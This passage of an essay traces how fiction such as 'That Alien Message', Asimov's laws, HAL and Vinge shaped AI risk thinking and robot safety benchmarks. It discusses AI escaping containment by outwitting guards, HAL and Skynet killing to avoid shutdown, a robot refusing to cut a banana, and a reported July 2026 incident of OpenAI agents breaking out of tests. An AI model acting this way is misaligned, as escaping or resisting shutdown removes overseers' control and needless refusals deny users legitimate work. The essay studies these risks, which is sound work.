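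The story illustrates that containment offers little protection if the prisoner can outwit the guards. Its guards are unusually careless, since they give the humans internet access after about half an hour and never notice how the humans use it. One reader proposed stricter measures, such as inspecting everything protein laboratories produce and wiring computers to destroy themselves if a program detected an anomaly. Others replied that a smarter system would find a route its guards had missed, and that nobody would pay for such defences until a disaster had proved the need. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out through a package server without having to persuade anyone, which gives the first reply some support.

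Yudkowsky leaves out what the humans do to the aliens afterwards, and his readers disagreed about it. One expected the humans to cooperate happily with their makers. Another thought they would want control of the hardware they ran on, for instance to move it away from an asteroid strike, and that this instrumental goal would put them at war with its owners.

### Argument or analogy?

Commenters on *That Alien Message* have had a long-running dispute about what the story can prove. One reader found the analogy "a bit disingenuous" because the humans grew up in a world whose physics they can compare to the pictures, while a new AI would have no such experience. Another answered that an AI with even read-only internet access would have all of humanity's accumulated knowledge, so the comparison roughly held if nobody took it too far.

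Today's language models strengthen that answer but also change the claim, because they learn from human writing. A system that has read physics textbooks does not need to work out relativity from an apple, and its success at physics would be little evidence of how much it could infer from a few images.

A third reader wanted a proof of concept, in which a program using a limited form of the ideal method would infer physics from a few frames. He was told that any AI able to do this would already be deadly unless somebody had made it friendly first. He replied that he had meant limited programs, not a full AI. His position seems the stronger one, because researchers can measure how efficiently small programs learn without endangering anyone, even if the results might not carry over to a superintelligence.

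Another reader warned against generalizing from fictional evidence, Yudkowsky's own term for treating events in a story as if they had happened. Someone replied that the story was useful against a different mistake, assuming something must be false because it is hard to imagine, and the first reader agreed. This is probably the best defence of the story, because a described example can weaken the claim that something is inconceivable without making it likely. The story reminded two readers of Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice*, in which an attempt to decode a message from the stars turns out completely differently, since each writer could choose his own ending.

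The comments also contain some evidence of influence. One reader said this post and the one before it were the most convincing things he had seen by Yudkowsky on the subject, and another said the ending had given him nightmares. A third said he liked the story because of what he already believed. These readers had all chosen to read and comment on a specialist blog, so their reactions are weak evidence of the story's effect on anyone else. The story has lasted within that community. More than a hundred later posts and comments link to it, and an animated version came out in September 2024.

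### Predicting a mind by imitating it

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky asks readers to understand an AI by imagining themselves in its place. His essay on aliens with human minds, *Humans in Funny Suits*, explains why this is an unreliable way to predict an AI.

Yudkowsky argues that we predict other people by using our own brains as a model, since nobody can calculate what each of another person's neurons will do. We imagine ourselves in the other person's situation, with their beliefs and mood, and see how we react. He calls this "empathic inference". It works fairly well because human brains share most of their complex machinery, and other humans were the only minds our ancestors had to predict in detail.

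People who predict another mind's behaviour by imagining themselves in its place will predict what a human would do, even when that mind works differently. Yudkowsky imagines an alien with no sense of humour watching the Marx Brothers. Better jokes wouldn't help, because the alien lacks the mental machinery to find anything funny. His most extreme example is natural selection, which builds complex living things without feeling anything. Even biologists struggled for a long time to stop treating it as if it thought like a person, and Yudkowsky doubts they would have succeeded without decisive experiments and clear mathematics.

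Another way to predict a strange mind is to ask what would achieve its goals. Someone who sees a chess program sacrifice its queen may suspect desperation, but would do better to look for the moves that win. This is harder with AI because its goals may be exactly what people are unsure about. Instrumental goals help because people can expect them without knowing the final goal. The escape in *That Alien Message* remains plausible despite Yudkowsky's own warning because prisoners of almost any kind could benefit from more control over their surroundings. They wouldn't have to resent captivity, although readers who take the humans' side will probably imagine that they do.

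### Russell's email and Carlsmith's second species

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, uses a joke about aliens to make a point about preparation in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In TIME's retelling, a superior alien civilization emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

Russell's joke works whether or not the aliens are friendly, because a sensible government would try to find out before they landed. It is less fair about timing, because the aliens have announced that they are coming and roughly when, whereas people who ignored AI risk could reasonably say that nobody knew whether or when comparable AI would arrive. After more than 30,000 people signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, Russell told TIME that "humanity returned to the office",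 meaning that governments had become willing to listen. He also thought it had become much more likely that general-purpose AI would arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe.

Carlsmith (2024), in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, gives a shorter comparison that he calls the "second species" argument. In this argument, artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems that can do most of the intellectual work humans can, would be like a second advanced species on Earth, and it is scary that they would be more powerful than we are. He also puts it as advice that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

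Carlsmith admits that this reasoning is far from airtight. A full argument would also need the premises that the new species might want things that conflict with human survival and that nothing would restrain it. Chimpanzees do illustrate dependence on a stronger species, since their future rests largely on human decisions about forests and hunting. But unlike humans with AI, they had no part in designing the stronger species.

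Most of Carlsmith's essay is about what the argument leaves out. He wishes people could meet a new kind of mind with curiosity and care as well as fear. One of his examples is the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*, in which the filmmaker Craig Foster visits a wild octopus every day until she reaches out and touches his hand. Carlsmith had a similar feeling when he first used GPT-3, an early language model, and wanted to ask it what it was. He thinks people who have learned not to treat a chatbot as human are too quick to decide that it is "just" a machine or "just" statistics.

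Foster had little to fear from an octopus, so Carlsmith also considers *Grizzly Man*, a documentary about Timothy Treadwell. Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, even though they did not see him as one.

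Gentleness of this kind is compatible with self-protection. Carlsmith points out that enemy soldiers have fears and families, but that this is no reason to fight the Nazis without violence. An AI company could take a system's possible welfare seriously while restricting what it can access. The two aims could still conflict, because confinement might harm a system that can suffer.

### Are language models alien minds?

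The economist Robin Hanson expects AI to be much less alien than these comparisons imply. According to Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Hanson thinks developers will make AIs that think and act roughly like humans because the AIs will have to fill jobs shaped around humans. He expects laws and social pressure to restrain these AIs as they restrain us. Language models provide another argument for Hanson's view, since a model trained on thousands of jokes and arguments about jokes can explain a Marx Brothers scene, which Yudkowsky's alien could not.

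Carlsmith replies that Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the economy will have values like ours. He also doubts that laws would protect people if AIs held most of the physical power. In his essay on gentleness, he warns that AIs will be "wearing human costumes", because developers train them to seem human and the AIs may have reasons to seem more human than they are. This would be the reverse of the problem in *Humans in Funny Suits*, since the AIs would act more human than they are.

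Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* discusses Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that a system could understand people thoroughly without sharing their goals. Reality corrects false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but it does not correct goals in the same way. A language model that misjudges what offends people will predict their words badly, and training will push it to improve. But a model could understand offence perfectly without having the goal of avoiding it. Developers also train models to behave well, but they can only do this on a limited range of cases, and a model with the wrong goals might behave well on all of them.

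Carlsmith objects that much of this applies to humans too. People also start from different values, and reflection takes them in different directions. He borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to San Francisco Bay Area train lines that share a track for many stops and then end up on opposite sides of the map. Two people may agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and still want very different things for the universe. If any difference in values made a powerful mind disastrous, most humans would be unsafe as well. The disagreement is therefore about how similar values have to be and how much power one mind will have to act on them.

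Calling language models "alien" therefore confuses knowledge of people with similarity to them. Models plainly know far more about people than a visitor from another star would, so the comparison is misleading in that respect. Whether their motives resemble ours is still an open question. Even if models did pick up motives from human text, those motives would not necessarily be like ours, because the text includes stories about murderous machines as well as kind people.

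### Aliens arrive finished

The aliens in Russell's email are already on their way, and humans had no say in what they are like, whereas AI developers, as Carlsmith notes in an aside, get to build the aliens. Developers can test weak systems before strong ones and look for bad behaviour while it is still fairly harmless. The tentacled creatures in *That Alien Message* seem to have no earlier simulated people to learn from, but a real company would have worked with many weaker models first, and some of those would probably have made clumsy attempts to escape.

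One reader of *That Alien Message* asked whether anyone could have built jets without first building propeller planes. This did not reassure him, because he expected many mistakes along the way and thought any traps would go off. Another reader added that mistakes do more harm as technology becomes more powerful.

Testing in stages helps only if weak systems show the faults that strong ones will have. A system might also hide its abilities, as the humans in the story do. People also need enough time between stages to understand what went wrong. The tests can be risky too, as OpenAI found in July 2026. But that incident also supports building in stages, because it exposed a containment failure before anyone had built a superintelligence.

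### Fear of outsiders

Hanson also complains that talk of powerful and very different AIs sets off a general fear of difference. He thinks "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong for the result. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the argument, people fear future AIs more than they fear future humans because they expect AIs to be more violent and to have worse values. Hanson denies both expectations, partly because he thinks human values will change enormously even without AI. If he is right, the extra fear is only favouritism towards our own kind.

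Carlsmith answers that some differences are good reasons for fear. If Bob differs from his neighbours in liking to murder people, they are right to worry about him gaining power. Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky and those who agree with him have nothing against silicon minds, and would generally care about a machine that could be happy. But Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling the values of future people, and thinks anyone trying to control the values of AIs should feel it too.

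Researchers could test whether comparing AI to aliens makes people more hostile to it. They could describe the same system as an alien visitor to one randomly chosen group, a new colleague to another and a piece of software to a third, then ask which restrictions each group would support. The effect might be small, as it was for the "killer robots" label in Young and Carpenter's survey.

First-contact stories may also mislead by dividing the world into the aliens and us. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that AIs might not form a united side. The reader argued that smart people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't see themselves as a group with shared interests. An AI planning a takeover would also risk exposure each time it asked another AI for help. Someone replied that this assumed many of the AIs were reliably on our side, and that without them the result for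 us might be much the same as if the AIs were united. The Moties, with their rival Masters, are less united than most fictional aliens. The July 2026 break-in was a mixed case, since many of the agents joined the activity against Hugging Face and others did not.

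## Asimov's robot stories and the idea of safety by rules

People who build a machine can try to settle in advance how it will behave, which the characters in first-contact stories never get to do. Isaac Asimov based a long series of stories on this idea. In "Runaround", which came out in March 1942, he spelled out three laws that his fictional manufacturers put into every robot's brain:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
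2. A robot must obey people, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The ranking of the laws matters as much as their content. A robot will refuse an order to push someone off a roof, but it will jump off the roof itself if ordered to. The Third Law makes self-preservation an explicit rule with the lowest priority, whereas AI researchers worry that it could arise as an instrumental goal that nobody wrote down.

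### "Runaround" as a small model

Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to restore the equipment that keeps them alive in the heat. Donovan casually tells a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool where conditions are dangerous for robots. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) recounts that Speedy's makers had given it an unusually strong Third Law because the robot was expensive. The engineers find it circling the pool, apparently drunk and quoting Gilbert and Sullivan.

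Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that Donovan's order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength of 20. The danger signal is zero at 500 metres and rises steadily to 50 at the edge of the pool, so at a distance of *r* metres its strength is

50 − *r*/10.

At 400 metres from the pool, the danger is 10, which is less than the strength of the order, so Speedy keeps going. At 200 metres, the danger is 30, and Speedy backs away. The two are equal at 300 metres, where Speedy can circle the pool indefinitely without fetching the selenium or giving up, because circling changes neither the danger nor the strength of the order.

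The engineers first try to drive Speedy home by using acid to make the area more dangerous. If this adds 10 to the danger everywhere, the balance point moves out to 400 metres and Speedy circles there. A firmer order, with a strength above 50, would have worked because it would outweigh the danger all the way to the pool. Finally, Powell walks out into the heat, where he will die unless Speedy helps him. The First Law, which might have a strength of 1,000 in this model, outweighs the other two, and Speedy rescues him.

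This deadlock occurs because Asimov's robots weigh the laws against each other. If they applied the laws strictly by rank, even a casual order would send Speedy straight into the pool, because obedience outranks self-protection. But under strict ranking, a one-in-a-million chance of hurting someone would also override every order, and a robot that followed the rule consistently could hardly move.

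### The Zeroth Law

In his later novels Asimov added the Zeroth Law, so numbered because it ranks above the other three. It forbids robots to harm humanity or, through inaction, to let it come to harm. Because it overrides the First Law, a robot may kill someone if it concludes that humanity will be better off.

With 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point saves 80,000 lives on average. Under this licence, a robot could kill a thousand people to achieve that and count the result as a large gain. But nobody can measure such a small change in such a large risk, so the robot would be deciding who dies by guessing about the future. Admiral Kutuzov's reasoning in *The Mote in God's Eye* could be abused in the same way.

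Asimov saw that a robot could harm people while trying to help humanity. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), a robot lets the Earth slowly become uninhabitable because it believes people will do better if they have to settle other planets. In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, a central computer decides that humanity can't be trusted with its own future and sends robots into the streets to take control.

### Two opposite lessons

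Readers of "Runaround" may conclude that good rules in the right order can make machines safe, because the First Law saves Powell's life. But the laws also cause the emergency, so readers may instead conclude that short rules fail as soon as a situation gets complicated.

Specialists have mostly concluded that Asimov's laws would not keep real robots safe. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, call the laws "fictional devices" that do not work in practice. They ask how a robot could know every way in which a person might come to harm, or obey instructions that people themselves find confusing. The Google DeepMind researchers Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, describe a robot that refuses to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. The First Law also forbids the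 robot to let the patient die, so the robot would break the law whether or not it operated.

Stuart Russell has proposed replacing fixed rules with a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out unsure what they are and learns them by watching people. If Speedy had been built this way, he would have had a reason to go back and ask how badly the men needed the selenium. According to Nautilus, Russell admits that his approach also has difficulties. In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen found serious flaws both in giving machines rules and in having them learn how to behave, and recommended combining the two.

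The idea of safety by rules still strongly influences the public. Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* uses the word "laws" because Asimov's are "so hard to avoid" in what people expect, although it does not propose actual laws.

### Rules for roboticists

In September 2010, two British research councils gathered engineers, lawyers, artists and social scientists to discuss robots. The group wrote five principles of robotics and published them online in 2011. The principles address the people who design, sell and use robots, because Boden and colleagues thought the worst fault of Asimov's laws was treating robots as people who could bear responsibility.

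One member, Joanna Bryson, says in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the group intended its first three principles as corrections of Asimov's three laws (EPSRC is the engineering research council). The ban on harming people became a rule against designing robots mainly as weapons, with an exception for national security because armies were already using robots. The rule that robots must obey people became a duty for people to design and operate robots within the law. The rule that robots must protect themselves became a rule about product safety, since in Bryson's view robots have no selves to protect. The other two principles are that robots should not deceive vulnerable users about being machines, and that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

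The drafts also show Asimov's influence. In October 2010 another member, the lawyer Edwards (2010), posted a preliminary version as "Three Laws for Roboticists", and the group at one point had a "0th" rule about the benefits of robots. These drafts and Bryson's account, which several co-authors confirmed, are good evidence that fiction framed the discussion. Any such group would probably have covered safety and liability, but it might not have begun with these three subjects in this order. The principles later went into a British standard on robot ethics, BS 8611.

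In 2009, before the British group, the American researchers Robin Murphy and David Woods published three laws of their own. The first, as Robohub reproduces it, applies to people instead of robots and forbids them to deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards.

In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott (2017) objects that the British principles too readily assume we know what future robots will be like. He suggests that some may combine the properties of tools with psychological capacities. He may be right about future robots, but a manufacturer could still be liable for damage done by a robot with such capacities.

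### The European Parliament's footnote

Asimov's laws also appear in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation. Parliament quoted all four laws in a footnote and wrote in the introduction that they must be regarded as directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots, because the laws cannot be converted into machine code. An earlier draft applied this reading only until robots became self-aware, "if ever", but the adopted version dropped that condition.

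The recital imposes no duties. The practical parts of the resolution deal with registration, compulsory insurance, compensation funds and, most controversially, a possible legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. None of these comes from Asimov, whose laws don't cover who pays for damage. The drafters clearly knew his stories, but there is no sign that the stories changed what they proposed.

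Some of the annexed material looks more like the British principles than like Asimov's laws. The European Parliament wrote that a code of conduct should treat "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents", and its licence for designers describes robots as products "designed using processes which ensure their safety and security". Both phrases match the British wording almost exactly. If the drafters took them from there, Asimov also influenced Parliament indirectly, through principles written to correct his laws.

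The resolution passed comfortably, though the published counts differ. A European Parliament summary gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, while EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017) gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. The Commission did not have to follow the resolution, but had to give reasons if it refused.

### Google DeepMind's robot constitutions

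Roboticists used to dismiss Asimov's laws as impractical. When asked in 2009 about building them into robots, they answered that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet and colleagues quote this remark to show how much has changed, since engineers can now give English rules to a language model that controls a robot.

DeepMind had already done so. For *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi, Finn and colleagues, 2024), researchers sent robots around four buildings for about seven months while a language model suggested tasks for them. They gave the model a "robot constitution", a list of written rules that it read before suggesting anything. Dave Bradley placed this document in Asimov's tradition, and the researchers themselves say that Asimov's laws inspired the foundational rules. They also explain two changes they made.

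They removed the clause about harm through inaction because their robots had limited abilities. They also put self-protection above obedience, because people were more likely to ask for something that would damage a robot than the other way round. Under these rules, Speedy would not have got stuck, because it would have refused to go near the pool. No rule would have required it to rescue Powell.

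The constitution also contained more mundane rules, such as staying away from living things, knives and electrical equipment, and lifting nothing heavier than a book. To test it, the researchers set up five scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. Only 18% of the model's suggested tasks were safe and feasible without the rules, compared with 70% with them and 83% when a second prompt containing the same rules filtered the suggestions. The researchers didn't test the part drawn from Asimov separately, but the ban on handling knives probably did more good in a scene with a knife than the general rule against injuring people.

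### The ASIMOV benchmark

In 2025 Sermanet and colleagues released a large set of test questions called the ASIMOV benchmark. Their paper opens with the plot of "Runaround", which they say motivates their main question of what set of written rules would best guide a robot. They had a model generate rules from particular situations, such as altered photographs of offices and kitchens, and then merge the rules into constitutions, whereas Asimov started with a few grand laws. They drew many of the test questions from reports of injuries treated in American hospitals.

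They also tested the Three Laws themselves by putting them in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. The model judged whether instructions violated the rules, and the researchers compared its answers with human judgements. They repeated the test after telling the model to swap its ideas of good and bad while still obeying its constitution. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Rules in the prompt | Normal | Good and bad swapped | Average |
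|---|---|---|---|
| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules inspired by science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The Three Laws did nearly as well as the best constitution when the model's own judgement was sound, but much worse when it wasn't, probably because a word like "harm" leaves so much to interpretation. A rule against leaving a fenced area, by contrast, means the same to a well-meaning model and a malicious one. The model scored 83.6% in the normal test with no constitution, but the researchers had to ask it a different and vaguer question, so the comparison doesn't show that the laws helped.

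The amendments were supposed to fix the laws by adding exceptions, such as telling the robot to minimize harm so that it could operate on a patient. They improved several other constitutions but made Asimov's worse. The best constitution's drawback is its length, about 300,000 characters, or a short novel. Even detailed rules needed interpretation. In a live demonstration, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because its rules protected fragile objects.

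Later tests with the ASIMOV name owe less to the stories. *ARC* (2026) reports that on ASIMOV-2.0, a version from 2025, every leading model tested violated physical constraints at a rate of at least 30%. Those models are no longer the newest. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures, among other things, whether a system asks for human help when it is uncertain, something Speedy did not do. In October 2026, *Inspect Robots* (2026) reported that four of six recent models, when controlling a robot, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object.

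### Written principles for language models

A hard-coded law is part of a program. An engineer might write a line that blocks any action for which a function called "injures a human" returns "true", and the computer would apply it every time. Writing that function would be the hard part, because it would have to give the right answer for a surgeon, a boxer and a dentist.

Developers also use written principles to train language models. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticizes it against a principle and rewrites it. Developers then train the model further on the results, as examples of better and worse answers, which makes it more likely to produce the better kind. No line of code in the finished model states the principle. DeepMind's robots get their rules in the prompt each time, but their model still has to interpret them.

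Coded rules and trained models fail differently. A faulty coded rule gives the same wrong answer every time, so engineers have a good chance of finding the mistake. A trained model may handle surgery sensibly even if nobody mentioned surgery, because its training data included a lot about surgeons, but it may also ignore a rule it can state correctly. Cameron Berg, who directs an AI research institute, told Nautilus that developers cannot instruct a model to be "pro-social" and consider the problem solved. Companies therefore combine loose principles with a few firm rules for the most dangerous subjects.

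A sceptic could say that comparing Asimov's stories with modern AI safety work flatters him. He wrote puzzles, and he chose laws that would fail in interesting ways that a clever engineer could sort out within a few pages. He also assumed away much of what makes AI safety hard. His robots know what a human is, and the factory always installs the laws successfully. Today's developers can't be sure that training has given a model the goals they intended.

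In Asimov's defence, the stories were never blueprints, and they describe one real problem accurately. People who write rules leave out cases, and rules that are sensible separately can conflict. Speedy is also less like a conventional program than the word "laws" suggests, since it weighs considerations of different strengths, as a trained model may do. This defence seems right about the difficulty of writing good rules, but it doesn't answer the complaint about getting a machine to adopt them. Powell could bet his life on the First Law because he knew that Speedy had it. *AutoRT* warns that a model may not follow its prompt, and its robots had an emergency stop button and, unless a barrier enclosed them, a person within sight.

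## What AI researchers took from science fiction: 2001, Vinge and the Culture

Engineers took up Asimov's laws of robotics decades after he wrote his robot stories. With *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), influence went both ways. Stanley Kubrick questioned AI researchers while preparing the film, and some of the children who watched it grew up to build computer systems.

### The advisers on 2001

One adviser was I. J. Good, a mathematician who had helped break German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. In 1965 Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes his conclusion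 that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. It omits the condition that comes next, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Much of the later work on AI risk is about how to meet that condition.

Paul Ceruzzi of the Smithsonian thinks HAL was mainly Good's creation. In a 2018 article reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *2001*, he doubts that Kubrick or his co-writer, Arthur C. Clarke, had much to do with it. The film supports only part of his view. HAL escapes human control, but he runs a spaceship and never designs a better computer, so the film has no intelligence explosion.

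Kubrick also consulted Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at MIT and later sat with John McCarthy on Jerry Pournelle's space-policy council. In *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2011, Minsky remembered that Kubrick first came to see him about computer graphics. Kubrick eventually decided that artists could draw better screens by hand, but he invited Minsky to the studio and asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky told him that they would have very good voices but probably wouldn't understand much of what they said. Kubrick used only the first half of this answer and made HAL understand speech so well that he can follow a conversation by reading lips.

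Minsky probably had little influence on the story. In *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, he says Kubrick wouldn't tell him the plot, so he knew only that there would be an intelligent machine. His clearest contribution was the design of the mechanical hands on the ship's pod. In *I created part of 2001*, he says he sketched them, probably on the back of an envelope, and Kubrick built exactly those hands. In Clarke's novel of the film, Minsky and Good make the discovery behind HAL. Dr. Dobb's quotes part of the passage, in which people learn in the 1980s to generate neural networks automatically and grow artificial brains. This resembles current practice, in which developers train neural networks instead of writing out their behaviour line by line.

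Minsky read science fiction as well as advising on it. Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, recounts that Clarke's fictional space elevator inspired Minsky to spend six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, trying and failing to design a pulley that could haul things into space. She also points out that Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though people often credit his fiction with it. She thinks stories very rarely inspire inventions.

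The software designer Stephen Wolfram saw *2001* when he was eight. In *Learning about the Future from 2001*, he counts himself among the builders of modern technology whom the film influenced "in larger or smaller ways". When he launched Wolfram|Alpha, a program that answers questions, he put a small homage to the film in its failure message, though this doesn't show that he copied anything in HAL's design. The Danny Reviews reviewer of *HAL's Legacy*, a book of essays on HAL and real computing, thought that many contributors had found the film personally inspiring, but people who agree to write about HAL are more likely than their colleagues to feel that way.

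### HAL's conflicting orders

HAL kills the astronaut Frank Poole in space and three hibernating crewmates, as The MIT Press Reader's *Did HAL Commit Murder?* recounts. The finished film gives little explanation. Viewers learn that HAL has wrongly reported a part as faulty, that Poole and Dave Bowman plan to disconnect him, and that he has known the mission's secret purpose all along.

Kubrick and Clarke explained HAL's behavior more fully in writing. In an early screenplay, mission control blames an "incompatible conflict" between HAL's "truth programming and the instructions to lie". The passage from Clarke's novel in LitCharts' *2001* likens HAL's discomfort at concealing the truth to guilt. Clarke gave the same explanation in his sequel *2010*. LIMSWiki's *HAL (robot)* summarizes it as a contradiction: HAL was designed to process information "without distortion or concealment" but was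 ordered to keep a discovery on the Moon secret. Killing the crew would let HAL continue the mission without having to deceive them.

In *Forget Skynet*, Rojas (2026) quotes the screenplay to argue that HAL is a better warning about AI than Skynet. Skynet becomes self-aware and decides that people are its enemies, whereas HAL is trying to reconcile orders that people gave him. Rojas draws on Stuart Russell, who argues that a catastrophe needs only a very capable machine and people who can't fully specify what they want. For example, someone who asks to get to the airport as quickly as possible doesn't add that the driver mustn't run anyone over or cut through a playground. A human driver knows this without being told, but a machine might not.

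HAL and Skynet have more in common than Rojas suggests. By his own account of *Terminator 2*, Skynet launches its missiles after frightened people try to shut it down, and HAL also kills after learning that he may be disconnected. Both machines protect themselves, possibly as an instrumental goal. HAL is the more useful example mainly because the audience can trace the disaster to a decision made on Earth. An engineer can ask what HAL's orders should have been, and the answer might prevent a similar disaster.

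But HAL can also mislead people. Clarke gave him something like a guilty conscience, and a reader might conclude that an AI has to suffer a breakdown before it becomes dangerous. An AI doesn't need conflicting orders to be dangerous either, since the passenger going to the airport gave only one order.

Rojas also compares HAL with the OpenAI agents that broke out of their tests in July 2026. Faced with tasks they apparently couldn't solve, some agents gave up, while others put more effort into reasoning and tried increasingly risky methods. Their task conflicted with the limits on their access, which is a little like HAL's position. But nobody had ordered them to keep a secret, and persistence explains their behaviour better than a conflict over honesty does.

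### Vinge's argument

Vernor Vinge worked in the mathematics department at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His novella *True Names* (1981) takes place partly in a shared virtual world where people hide behind invented identities. Kelly (2010) notes in *Singular Visionary* that the novella came out three years before William Gibson's better-known *Neuromancer* and that many internet veterans say it shaped their ideas about privacy and anonymity. In Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), scientists unknowingly set off the Blight, a superintelligence that destroys civilizations across the galaxy.

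In March 1993, Vinge presented his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He used "singularity" for the point beyond which existing ways of predicting the future stop working. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ran out in 2023 without a machine that outdid people at nearly everything, but the later date he gave, 2030, has not yet passed.

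Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. People might also become superhuman through very close links to computers, or through biology. After any of these, the new minds would drive progress, including the creation of still better minds, and each step would take less time than the one before. Vinge quoted Good's passage at length, including its condition, and thought Good had failed to follow it through. He wrote that such a machine would not be our tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

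The rest of Vinge's argument is that nobody could stop this or make it safe. He thought that every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. His example of a ban was the fictional law against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune*. The historical record is more mixed. Most governments agreed in the 1970s to give up biological weapons, and many kept their word, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme.

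Vinge also thought that containment would fail. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for a year while about 32 seconds passed for the masters. Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Yudkowsky used much the same situation fifteen years later in *That Alien Message*. He had read Vinge by then, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove that he took the idea from this essay.

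The prisoner in the house is only a fast human, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He thought a strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. Running a dog's mind very fast for a thousand years, he suggested, would probably not produce a single human insight. Similarly, people may be unable to imagine what a better mind than theirs would think of. This makes containment look harder still, but it also weakens any confident prediction, including Vinge's, about what such a mind would do.

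Vinge objected to Asimov's laws because he thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so commercial competition would favour the dangerous versions. Unlike most criticism of Asimov, this argument doesn't depend on the rules being badly written. But it assumes that buyers care more about ability than reliability, and a bank might well prefer a slightly weaker system that never emptied an account by mistake.

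Vinge was less certain than his opening suggests. He wrote that if he was wrong, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate its design. He reported a 1992 workshop where most participants thought hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years, but a minority thought existing hardware might be ten billion times too weak. He also hoped that improving human intelligence would prove safer than building AI, and he suggested projects such as chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhanced individuals could become a sinister elite, and by the end Vinge was sure only that these projects might give people more options.

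Vinge drew on fiction throughout the essay. He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel the problem, because they could no longer imagine the near future in detail. He cited Larry Niven's story "The Ethics of Madness" as the most chilling picture he knew of a mind that lives for thousands of years without growing. Later novelists took up the singularity from Vinge, as SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* notes, so Good's paper influenced a film, Vinge's essay and, through the essay, a new generation of novels.

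### How Vinge changed one reader's life

Yudkowsky gives the clearest account of Vinge's effect on someone who went on to work on AI risk, though it concerns a different text, the collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) describes borrowing the book from the library and finding a sentence on page 47 that predicted history would reach "a kind of singularity" and pass beyond human understanding. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he had found his life's work. Within months he published his own essay on the subject. In another message, from December 1998, he said the book had changed his life at 16.

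This is unusually good evidence because Yudkowsky named the book and the page, wrote only a few years after the event, and did what he said he would do. But the book didn't make him afraid of AI. In 1998 he wanted to reach the singularity, and he had spent a lot of time telling other people to worry about getting there. He accepted that superhuman minds might take people apart for their atoms simply because it was efficient. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater", and said the odds hardly affected his commitment.

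Yudkowsky began to treat AI as a danger that people should work to prevent only in the years that followed. Vinge's influence explains why he took up the subject, but not why he later changed his view of it. If he had started with *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he might have learned of the danger sooner. Yudkowsky has since persuaded many other people of the danger, so Vinge's indirect influence on the field is probably large. One reader's story doesn't show how many others came to AI risk directly through Vinge.

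### What twenty researchers read

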